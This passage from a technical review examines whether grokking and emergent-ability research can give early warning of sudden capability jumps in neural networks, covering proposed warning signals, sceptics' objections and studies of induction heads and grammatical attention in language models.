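This entropy equals 1 if the variation is spread evenly over all *d* directions and 0 if it all lies along one. In Truong and colleagues' transformers, *d* was 128. The typical starting entropy, 0.78, is what an even spread over 44 directions would give, and 0.61 corresponds to about 19 directions. Computing the entropy requires no labels, and they computed it from training examples.

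The researchers trained ten transformers on addition modulo 97, which grokked after 14,360 steps on average. They report that entropy fell below a critical value of 0.609 in every run, on average 1,020 steps before the jump. This claim combines two different measurements. The 1,020 steps are counted from an alarm that goes off when entropy drops by more than 0.05 within a short window. The value 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, which could be calculated only after the runs had finished. Individual runs grokked at entropies from 0.584 to 0.654, so a run at the upper end would have grokked before its steadily falling entropy reached 0.609.

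Truong and colleagues do attempt the hardest thing, a running forecast of the time left:

steps remaining = 245,000 × (*H* − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.709, this gives about 5,500 steps. They tested the formula by fitting it on nine runs and applying it to the tenth, holding out each run in turn. The headline error is about 4 per cent, but that applies to forecasts made one step before the jump, when a forecast of "now" would have almost no error. They also report an average warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from the first moment when a forecast came within 20 per cent of the truth, but an observer cannot recognise that moment during a run. The most informative figure is their 95 per cent interval for a single run, which is plus or minus 6,000 steps in networks that take about 14,000 steps to grok.

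On the permutation task, all ten runs grokked, but the entropy alarm went off before the jump in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the short runs, which left little time for a 1,000-step window to detect a fall in entropy. Entropy at the jump also differed, at 0.655, so the threshold would need recalibrating for each new task, which requires letting at least one network grok first.

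### Ahead of what?

A signal's lead time depends on how the jump is dated. Golwala dates it to the first check at which test accuracy exceeds 95 per cent, Truong and colleagues use 99 per cent, and Xu requires three consecutive checks at 98 per cent or better. These points are all near the end of the rise, so a signal can appear well before them and still come after test accuracy has visibly started to improve.

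Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and examined them every 250 steps; 29 grokked. Like Golwala, they date the jump to 95 per cent accuracy. Average accuracy was already 16 per cent 3,000 steps before that point, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing, and had reached around 60 per cent some 900 steps before it. In networks like these, a warning 1,000 steps ahead of the "jump" would come when the improvement was already visible in the test score.

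Golwala's figures also support this. In a separate experiment with five runs, Golwala recorded accuracy 200 steps after each alarm. It was 7 per cent in one run, between 31 and 37 per cent in three, and 99 per cent in the other. ILDR needs held-out examples with correct answers, and anyone who has those can calculate test loss and test accuracy directly. Golwala found that ILDR did better than signals based on weights and gradients, but did not compare it with test loss or test accuracy.

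Xu's results show the same effect. For six of the runs, the paper also gives the step at which accuracy first reached 95 per cent. Measured to that point, the average lead falls from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. In one Dyck run, the alarm came at step 200, accuracy first reached 95 per cent at step 1,000, and the run met the stricter test only at step 7,500. Most of the 7,300-step lead under the stricter test therefore came after accuracy had first reached 95 per cent. Still, unlike some other signals, the alarm came before the jump in all six runs by either definition.

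One such signal is effective rank, the number of directions that a table of weights really uses. Several researchers had noticed it falling around the time of the jump and suggested that this compression causes grokking. Mehendale and Chopra found that it fell fastest about 900 steps after the jump, whether the jump came at step 6,500 or step 21,000. The fall began about 1,900 steps before the jump, but by then test accuracy had already passed 10 per cent in 28 of 29 runs. Forcing the weights to use fewer directions from the start didn't speed up grokking and often prevented it. Rank compression is a good sign that a network has grokked or is grokking.

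They also timed the measures from Nanda and colleagues. Restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before the jump, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps before. These are midpoints within the last few thousand steps, and both curves start to move earlier. But even though these measures were built with full knowledge of the solution, much of their change happened while the test score was rising.

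### Runs that never grok

Label-free signals do worst on false alarms. Mehendale and Chopra tested one called the Fourier inverse participation ratio, which measures how nearly each neuron's weights follow a single wave, without specifying which wave. This is close to what Nanda and colleagues would have watched for if they had known only that the solution would consist of waves. Mehendale and Chopra set an alarm to go off when the ratio rose well above its average over an initial stretch of training. When that stretch was 5,000 steps, the alarm gave early warning in all 14 transformers that grokked in that test, typically 5,250 steps ahead, but it also went off in all seven that memorised the table and never grokked.

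They ran the same test on a simpler kind of network, using five networks with random answers as the runs that could never generalise. Out of 63 combinations of signal, initial stretch and threshold, exactly one caught all 15 grokking runs early without a false alarm. It used the size of the gradient and an initial stretch of 5,000 steps. Changing only the length of that stretch shows how fragile it was:

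| Initial stretch | Early warnings in 15 runs that grokked | False alarms in 5 runs that could not |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 steps | 15 | 5 |
| 5,000 steps | 15 | 0 |
| 10,000 steps | 3 | 3 |

With 63 attempts, one success is about what luck might produce, and Mehendale and Chopra call the result exploratory.

The commutator defect has a similar weakness. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs on SCAN and Dyck, but the evidence is that none of the controls grokked, which doesn't show that the alarm stayed silent. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), includes two arithmetic operations, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and *a*³ + *ab*, on which the networks never generalised. The defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its starting level, well past the tenfold rise in the alarm's definition. It rose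 higher in many runs that grokked, but the curves for the two groups overlapped early in training, and by the paper's own account they can be told apart only in retrospect.

Truong and colleagues found that spectral entropy can fall without grokking following. When they trained a network without attention on addition modulo 41, its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below any threshold they found elsewhere, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The representation had concentrated into a few directions, but not into the waves that solve the problem. They conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary for grokking in their setting, but not sufficient.

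Golwala includes no runs that failed to grok without intervention, so the false-alarm rate of ILDR is unknown. An alarm does not guarantee that a network will grok if training is then changed. When Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value as soon as the alarm went off, two of three networks failed to grok within 20,000 steps.

A falling entropy or a rising defect is evidence that a network is still reorganising after it has memorised its data, which training accuracy would not show. But sometimes no new ability follows, so neither signal reliably predicts one.

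### Theories that made predictions

Another approach is to explain why networks grok and use the explanation to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Varma and colleagues did this in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). They proposed that a network forms a memorising circuit quickly and a generalising circuit slowly. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

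Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because only the memorising circuit needs larger weights for a larger training set. At some critical size the two are equally efficient. If a network that has grokked on a large training set continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. A network that trains on a set close to the critical size should end up with some of each circuit, giving a late rise to a middling test score, which they called semi-grokking. They predicted both effects before observing them in experiments.

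These predictions were made from the theory before the behaviour was known. They specify which training sets should produce full, partial or no generalisation, but not the step at which a particular network will change.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the related idea that grokking begins once a network is big enough to memorise its training set, and found that networks well above the estimated size still learned the rule without any delay. They trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime, using half of each table. By having networks memorise random answers, they estimated that each weight could store about 0.785 bits. Half the table for 113 contains about 43,300 bits of answers, so a network of roughly 55,000 weights should be able to memorise it.

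What mattered, they argue, is which solution arrives first. They compared two times:

- **Memorisation time** is the number of epochs a network needs to fit a table of the same size filled with random answers.
- **Generalisation time** is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on held-out entries of the real table.

Small networks took less time to generalise than to memorise, so there was no delay. Both times fell as networks grew, but memorisation time fell faster, and above some crossing size networks memorised first and grokked. Across ten primes, ranking by crossing size almost perfectly matched ranking by the size at which grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988, though grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent smaller than the crossing size.

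Some of that agreement is built in. Grokking is by definition a gap between fitting the training set and generalising, and Song and Ye measured the generalisation time by training each network until it generalised. To that extent the hindsight problem is back. The more demanding test was to extrapolate. They fitted a formula to each of the two times, using primes from 97 to 139:

generalisation time = *A* × *p*^−0.452 × *P*^−1.11

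memorisation time = *B* × *e*^(15.5 *f*)

Here *p* is the prime, *P* is the number of weights, *f* is the fraction of the network's capacity that the training set would fill, and *A* and *B* are constants. For *p* = 113, the formulas cross at about 240,000 weights and again at about 5 million, where networks are so large that they generalise as fast as they can memorise. Grokking should occur between those sizes. A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorise, so the crossings move closer together. They meet at *p* ≈ 168 (95 per cent interval 149 to 193). Above that, no network size should show a delay in all ten random starts, which is Song and Ye's criterion for consistent grokking.

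Song and Ye checked this on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried produced grokking in all ten runs, as the formulas implied. But they found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, so the predicted boundary was too low. The formulas got the trend right for tables not used to fit them, which is more than any of the warning signals has shown about whether networks will grok. But the offset between the crossing and the start of grokking changed with the training settings and the task, so Song and Ye would need new calibration runs before making a numerical prediction about a new task.

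## Why do sceptics doubt that toy results carry over?

The evidence so far comes from small networks trained on artificial puzzles. The safety argument is about frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, which are vastly larger and learn mostly from text. Sceptics doubt that the findings transfer. Some attribute grokking to the training settings, others to the amount of data, and others think the suddenness comes from how researchers measure performance.

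### Poor training settings

Quintin Pope, who reviews papers on AI alignment, was at first very excited about grokking, but by 2023 had concluded that it was probably an unimportant side effect of how researchers had trained their networks. In Pope's view, a network groks when a poor training set-up makes it memorise first, and some weak pressure in that set-up, such as weight decay, eventually leads it to the general rule. An ideal set-up would lead it to the general rule from the start. Developers of a very capable system would presumably use a good set-up, so Pope saw little reason to expect results about grokking to apply to such a system.

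The main evidence for this view is that researchers can switch grokking on and off. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) did so in *Omnigrok* by controlling the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They first trained networks at different fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test loss at each norm. Plotted against the norm, training loss forms an L, high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero beyond a certain point. Test loss forms a U, with its lowest point near a critical norm. Above that norm, a network can fit its training set perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

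A network that starts well above the critical norm quickly finds a memorising solution, because there are many of them nearby. After that, the training examples provide almost no further push, and the network has to wait for weight decay to shrink its weights. If weight decay is the only thing moving them, the wait is roughly

*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀ / *w*_c) / (*ηγ*)

where *w*₀ is the starting norm, *w*_c is the critical norm, *η* is the learning rate and *γ* is the weight decay. Suppose a network starts at twice the critical norm with a learning rate of 0.001. With a weight decay of 1, it needs about 690 steps to come down to the critical norm, and with a weight decay of 0.1 it needs about 6,900.

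Liu and colleagues checked this with a small network trained to imitate another. When they doubled its starting weights, it never generalised without weight decay, grokked with a little, and generalised faster with a lot. The time it took to fit the training set didn't depend on weight decay, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to it. When they halved the starting weights, the network generalised quickly at every setting they tried.

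Researchers also produced grokking on more ordinary tasks by enlarging the networks' starting weights. For handwritten digits, they also cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. The network fitted the training set quickly, but its test accuracy rose much later. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and six times the usual starting weights. The network fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, though the rise was less sharp. A network that predicted a property of molecules behaved similarly with three times the usual starting weights. Neither the review network nor the molecule network showed grokking with standard starting weights.

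Liu and colleagues also produced the reverse effect on addition modulo 113, the task that Nanda and colleagues used. When they started a transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose nearly together.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, turned this line of criticism on the research field. They call grokking an edge case, meaning a surprising effect that rarely appears in practical applications. They point out that the effect weakens as datasets grow, that producing it on other kinds of data takes greatly inflated starting weights, and that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. (Other researchers have reported grokking-like delays in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model.)

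Jeffares and van der Schaar still see a use for grokking. They distinguish narrow hypotheses, which explain one odd effect, from broad theories about how networks learn, and argue that edge cases are good places to test the broad theories. They note that work on grokking also had a practical benefit, because it led one group to find a numerical fault in softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, and to design a more stable version. More generally, they conclude that if an ability seems to appear suddenly during training, researchers should look for a better measure of the steady improvement underneath.

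Bad settings are harder to blame for the original arithmetic results, because those networks grok with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the network represents numbers. At first the representation has no useful order, so the network has to treat every sum in the table as a separate fact, which means nearly 12,800 facts for addition modulo 113. Once the representation is orderly, the number of cases the network has to tell apart grows only in proportion to the modulus. The disordered representation needs larger weights, so starting weights that suit it are too large for the orderly one.

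Handwritten digits differ from arithmetic because the raw image is already a good representation. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving the representation raises accuracy from 95 to 100 per cent on digits, compared with from chance to 100 per cent in arithmetic.

Whether a set-up is good therefore depends on the task and on what the network has already learned. This makes Pope's assumption less safe. A frontier model learns a huge number of skills under one set of training choices, and choices that suit most of those skills could be poor for a few. Nobody in this debate has shown that this happens, though. Liu and colleagues thought that grokking might occur in language tasks, where good representations of words are essential, but in 2022 they had seen no clear sign of it in large language models. They suggested that the best representation of language might be much messier than that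 of arithmetic, and that a pretrained model does not have to learn its representations from scratch.

Pope also objected that most grokking experiments compare a general rule with pure memorisation, which does not generalise at all. Better settings would not resolve this objection. In realistic training, a network could learn any of several rules that fit the training data, and the important question is which one it learns. A network that groks modular addition provides little evidence about that.

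### Reading the data only once

Even with poor settings, a network can only get stuck on memorised answers if it trains on the same examples many times. In pretraining, a language model trains on most of its text about once, so it never reaches a perfect score on a small training set and then stays there for thousands of steps. Each new batch also works as a kind of test, since the model has not trained on it before. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that this is why people who train large models expect test curves to follow training curves closely.

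Nanda and colleagues also found that grokking in small networks depended on limited training data. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, drawing new random numbers at every step. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so the network almost never saw one twice. Training and test loss coincided throughout, and there was no grokking. When they limited the network to 700 sums, grokking returned.

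They got the same result on two other tasks. In one, the network read a random sequence of symbols in which one stretch appeared twice, and it had to predict the repeated part. In the other, it read a sequence of numbers from 0 to 19 and had to output the only one above 9. Both tasks produced grokking when the network had only 512 training examples, but not when it trained on fresh examples.

The amount of data mattered in modular addition too. With the modulus raised from 113 to 401, 30 per cent of the addition table came to about 48,000 sums, and the network learned the rule immediately at every weight decay tried, from 0.3 to 8. It also generalised immediately with 20 per cent of the table. With 5 or 10 per cent, it memorised the sums and never generalised, so none of the four amounts produced a delay between memorising and generalising.

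This is a convincing argument against expecting the classic form of grokking in pretraining, but it has a gap, because a model may fit some parts of its data long before others. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, note that language models usually underfit their training text as a whole but may already fit particular patterns in it, such as the addition of numbers. An overall loss that is still falling is therefore weak evidence about any one skill.

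### Abrupt learning without a delay

The fresh-data experiments support this objection, but they also provide the best reply to it. A network trained to add two five-digit numbers learned each of the six digits of the sum in a separate, abrupt fall in loss. The first fall began at around step 150 and the second at around step 270. Memorisation can't explain these falls, because the network had nothing to memorise. The loss also fell sharply on the other two tasks when the network acquired the method it needed. In modular addition, when the training set was large enough to close the gap between training and test loss, both losses still fell sharply some way into training.

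Grokking therefore combines two things that can occur separately. The delay is the time between fitting the training data and generalising. Abruptness is about how short a stretch of training the improvement takes. Experiments have produced every combination:

| | Gradual improvement | Abrupt improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Long delay | Division modulo 97 without weight decay | Addition modulo 113 with 30 per cent of the table |
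| No delay | The puzzle about an odd number of 1s, in some wide networks | Five-digit addition with fresh examples |

Nanda and colleagues attribute the delay in grokking to limited data combined with weight decay or a similar pressure. They also suggest, more speculatively, that the change is abrupt because a circuit's parts are only useful together.

The task with the repeated stretch illustrates this. The network solves it with two components. The first records, for every symbol, which symbol came just before it. The second finds the place where the preceding symbol was the same as the current one, and copies the symbol there. For instance, suppose the sequence so far is 7, 2, 8, 3, 1, 9, 3. The current symbol is 3, and the earlier 3 was followed by 1, so the network predicts 1.

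Neither component helps on its own. The symbols are random apart from the repeat, so knowing the preceding symbol doesn't help predict the next one, and the copying component has nothing to look up until the first component exists. Gradual training should therefore have trouble starting to build either one.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that the copying component begins to develop because another part of the network averages over all earlier symbols. That average includes the preceding symbol, which may be enough to make copying slightly useful. From then on, improving either component makes the other more useful, so both develop faster and faster. Wang and colleagues found the same sort of mutual reinforcement between the weights for each wave in modular addition. This reinforcement comes from the structure of the task, so it doesn't require a small training set.

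The safety argument depends on change being abrupt, not delayed. Its second premise is that behaviour can change quickly, and none of its four premises involves memorisation. A model trained on all of its data only once could still acquire a dangerous skill over a short stretch of training.

However, the case for early warning is weaker without the delay between memorisation and generalisation. Restricted loss was informative in the main modular-addition run partly because it removed the noise from leftover memorisation. In a network with no memorised answers, a circuit should lower the test loss almost as soon as it works. Any hidden progress would have to happen earlier, while the circuit was still too weak to affect the answers.

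Barak and colleagues' experiments with fresh strings of bits show that hidden progress can happen without memorisation. But the length of the warning period in grokking experiments is a poor guide to its length in a model trained on each example only once.

### Suddenness that comes from the measurement

Grokking may also look abrupt because of how researchers plot or score their results. Pope raised the simplest version of this objection about the famous division run, which Power and colleagues plotted on a logarithmic axis. Pope estimated that the rise in test accuracy took 80 to 95 per cent of the training steps, depending on where one places its start and end. Pope also accepted that grokking can be fast, most often with explicit weight decay. Pope's criticism applies to that graph, but it doesn't explain the faster runs.

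A more general doubt concerns jumps in ability that appear as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called these jumps emergent abilities and said that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps result from how performance is scored.

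Their argument starts with the loss per token, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose this loss falls smoothly as models get larger. The probability of getting one token right is then

*p* = *e*^(−loss)

which also changes smoothly. As with the ten-step task earlier, the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is *p*^*L* if the errors are independent. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L* × (1 − *p*), which is a much gentler function of *p*. For an answer of ten tokens, the scores compare as follows:

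| Probability per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model eliminates two of its five errors, but its success rate barely changes. A small test set can also make a model with some ability appear to have none. With 100 questions, a model that gets each token right half the time has about a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero.

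Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by counting the token changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure.

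They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under two scores. One gives full marks only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the correct option in a multiple-choice question gets the highest probability. The researchers then created a jump where nobody had reported one. A family of small networks that compressed and rebuilt images improved smoothly, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff.

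This work drew attention partly because it seemed to remove a reason for fear. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in ever larger models. But in the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have such abilities. They also acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

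Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from a single training run. A jump that this arithmetic explains still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, as Barak argued, but it would be much easier to foresee. An evaluator could track the probability of each token and extrapolate, without looking inside the model. The first premise of the safety argument fails in such cases, because behaviour was never flat when measured with a suitable score.

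### Jumps on continuous scores

Modular addition doesn't fit this explanation. The answer is a single token, so it doesn't depend on a string of steps all succeeding, and in the main run by Nanda and colleagues the flat stretch and the later drop both appeared in test loss, which is a continuous score. The drop happened during a cleanup phase that lasted 4,600 of the 40,000 epochs, so it was quick relative to the run but not instantaneous. The explanation also fails for networks that see fresh data in five-digit addition, because the abrupt falls were in the loss on individual digits.

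These are still toy tasks, but Du and colleagues looked for something similar in language models of more realistic size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on twelve sets of questions and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Checkpoints with the same loss did about equally well, whichever model they came from.

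On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, all three models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to rise.

To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of four-option exam questions with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, also stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold.

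The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It did fall before the threshold, but this turned out not to mean that the models were learning the answers. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random gets an average Brier score of 1.5. It could improve this to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning anything more about the subject. Before the threshold, the models in the experiment did no better than 0.75. In the earlier debate, Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to smooth out the jumps in the performance of LaMDA, a family of language models from Google, but a smooth Brier curve doesn't by itself show that the ability grew smoothly.

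Du and colleagues' result is good evidence that a continuous score can stay flat and then start to move, in which case extrapolating from the flat part would fail. It is not evidence of a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually past the threshold as the loss fell, and an evaluator who tested regularly would have seen them rising. The researchers measured only the models' outputs, so their result doesn't show whether anything relevant was forming inside the models beforehand. Developers can predict a model's overall loss fairly well, but to predict from it when a new ability will appear, they would also have to know the threshold for that ability.

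### Jumps that averaging hides

All-or-nothing scores can make gradual changes look sudden, but averages can hide sudden ones. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each within a different 1 per cent of its training. The average score would rise in an almost straight line, even though the model learned each skill abruptly. Something similar happened in the five-digit experiment, where the fall in loss for the second digit was invisible in the average because it overlapped with the end of the first digit's fall.

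Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such changes in a smooth loss curve. They split the loss in two ways, by individual example and by direction of movement in the space of possible weights. For a small step of training, the contribution of one direction to the change in an example's loss is roughly

(slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

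with a correction for curvature. Suppose a step moves the weights by 0.1 in each of two directions. If an example's loss has a slope of −2 in the first and 1.5 in the second, the contributions are −0.2 and +0.15. The total loss falls by only 0.05, which conceals a much larger gain in the first direction. After adding up these contributions over training, the researchers grouped together examples whose curves had similar shapes.

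The new method for grouping examples was tested on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The model's ordinary loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not pick out the sums that involve carrying a 1, which made up at most 51 per cent of any group. The new method produced a group in which 97 per cent of the examples involved a carry. None of the groups based on ordinary curves had their main change after step 1,000, but 36 per cent of the new method's groups did.

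The method also worked on a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It found groups of examples that shared a grammatical pattern, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several of these groups had sudden changes along one direction while their ordinary loss was smooth.

These results make it plausible that a smooth loss curve hides many small jumps, as Nanda and Lieberum had speculated. But the 36 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kangaslahti and colleagues date each change to the moment when the curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The figure therefore counts late changes, whether or not they were abrupt.

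The researchers also kept only the directions in which average loss fell over the whole run, and within each direction, only the examples that improved. They could make those selections only after training, so the method has the same hindsight problem as restricted loss. It also takes a lot of computation. In the arithmetic experiment, they measured the loss every 20 steps, and they warn that this may not be feasible for larger models, where less frequent checkpoints would make the groups harder to find.

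## Do language models build abilities before they show them?

A model's internals can give advance warning of a change in behaviour only if the mechanism behind it starts forming before the behaviour changes. This happened in small networks that learned modular addition. In language models, researchers have found some cases where the mechanism and the behaviour changed together, which leaves no time for a warning, and a few where the mechanism came first.

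### Induction heads form along with the ability

The attention component in each layer of a transformer is divided into heads, and each head draws on some earlier tokens more than others. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied heads that complete repeated patterns, which they call induction heads. An induction head is the copying component from Nanda and colleagues' task with a repeated stretch of symbols. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token's representation a record of the token before it.

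Olsson and colleagues showed the effect on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After induction heads formed, a model got better at completing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The corresponding ability is in-context learning, which here means predicting later tokens better than earlier ones because there is more text to draw on. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In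 the large models, the rise came perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

Induction heads formed in the same window, so there was no measurable lead. The researchers had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so they could have missed a short lead there. Even a perfect detector for induction heads would have given little extra warning, since anyone with a checkpoint could have compared the two losses directly.

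To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers made them easier to build. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position. In the modified models, each head used a blend:

new key = *s* × (the token's own key) + (1 − *s*) × (the previous token's key)

where the head learns the value of *s*, between 0 and 1. Every key can now carry information about the previous token, so the helper head in the earlier layer is no longer needed. One-layer models, which otherwise never learned much from context, now did so, and deeper models did so earlier than before.

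In small models made only of attention layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not try this on their largest models. They warn that another change at the same time, such as the model gaining a general ability to combine layers, may have produced both the heads and the improvement.

### Gradual parts can produce a sharp change

Even when a mechanism seems to appear all at once, its parts may have been growing gradually. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined this in a two-layer transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Each training example showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character that matched one of them. The network had to supply the third character's label. Labels were random in every example, so the network could find the answer only by looking back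 at the labelled characters. For a long time it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

In a method they call clamping, the researchers held some of the network's internal values at what a finished circuit would produce, from the first step of training, and let the rest learn normally. This separated three parts of the circuit, which mark each token with the previous one, match the new character to the earlier one, and copy the label to the output. With everything else clamped, copying improved smoothly and matching almost as smoothly. The sharp change took about 200,000 steps in the unclamped network and about 75,000 with only the marking part clamped.

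A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why parts that learn smoothly alone can produce a jump together. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the output depends on their product, which should equal 1. Training then changes *a* at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *bc* × (1 − *abc*)

and the other two in the same way. If *b* and *c* are clamped at 1, *a* starts improving immediately, and its distance from 1 halves every 0.7 units of time. If all three start at 0.1, each one holds back the others. After 5 units of time the product is still below 1 per cent of its target. It reaches 50 per cent at about 9.1 units and 90 per cent at about 10.

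When Singh and colleagues trained the network with a single head in its second layer, the change was still sharp, which points to interaction between the parts. This counts against the description of the work in Barez and colleagues' survey, which attributes the sharp change to the combined effect of many heads that develop gradually. The heads do act as backups for one another. The strongest head alone was right about 98 per cent of the time, and so were the others without it. If deleting one head has no effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the head does nothing.

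The clamping results suggest that an observer could find half-built parts during a plateau. But Singh and colleagues could isolate these parts only because they already knew what the finished circuit looked like, and they doubt that existing progress measures would have revealed them. More kinds of character slowed matching, and more labels slowed copying. Since each part learns much faster in isolation, they suggest that researchers might be able to test how a change in data will shift the timing of the full network's sudden improvement without waiting for it to happen.

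### Attention to grammar came before grammatical ability

An internal change came first in BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it on books and Wikipedia. Some of its attention heads came to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often the word that head linked to most strongly was the right one.

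They measured the ability itself with BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

Both scores rose abruptly, the attention score first. The researchers dated each rise to the point where the curve bent upwards most sharply. Both points came during a steep fall in loss at around steps 20,000 to 30,000, so the attention score probably led by no more than about 10,000 steps. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous versions of both scores, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

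However, the attention structure appeared before the improvement on the grammar test only. The loss on hidden words began to fall steeply when the structure appeared, and scores on other language tasks jumped too. Someone watching the loss would have known just as early that something was happening, though not that it involved grammar.

To test causation, Chen and colleagues interfered with the structure during training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever heads linked grammatically related words. With this penalty in place throughout, neither jump clearly appeared. At step 100,000, the model scored 67 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary model. By step 300,000, the scores were 62 and 75 per cent. Guessing would score 50, so the model trained with the penalty had still learned some grammar. Its loss also had a separate early drop, at around step 6,000, apparently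 because it learned to use more distant words when the grammatical links were suppressed.

When Chen and colleagues rewarded the structure instead of penalizing it, the model scored about the same on BLiMP as the ordinary model and had a much worse loss. Across 25 ordinary BERT models trained from different random starts, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar. The attention score may therefore help predict that grammatical ability will appear, but it's a poor guide to how good the model will be. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely related to the structure rather than the structure itself.

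### Recall circuits formed while fact learning stood still

The clearest lead comes from *How do language models learn facts?*, in which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birthdate, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a home city. The model trained on many differently worded biographies of each person. The researchers tested it on wordings it had not seen, measuring its loss on the words that stated the facts.

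The model quickly learned how common each answer was, for instance how many people lived in Cairo. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible from knowing these frequencies but nothing about any individual. After the plateau, it began to connect people with their facts. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model was building a way to look up facts. To recall where someone lives, it has to carry information from the name to the place in the sentence where the answer belongs. The model's attention to the name when predicting the answer rose throughout the plateau.

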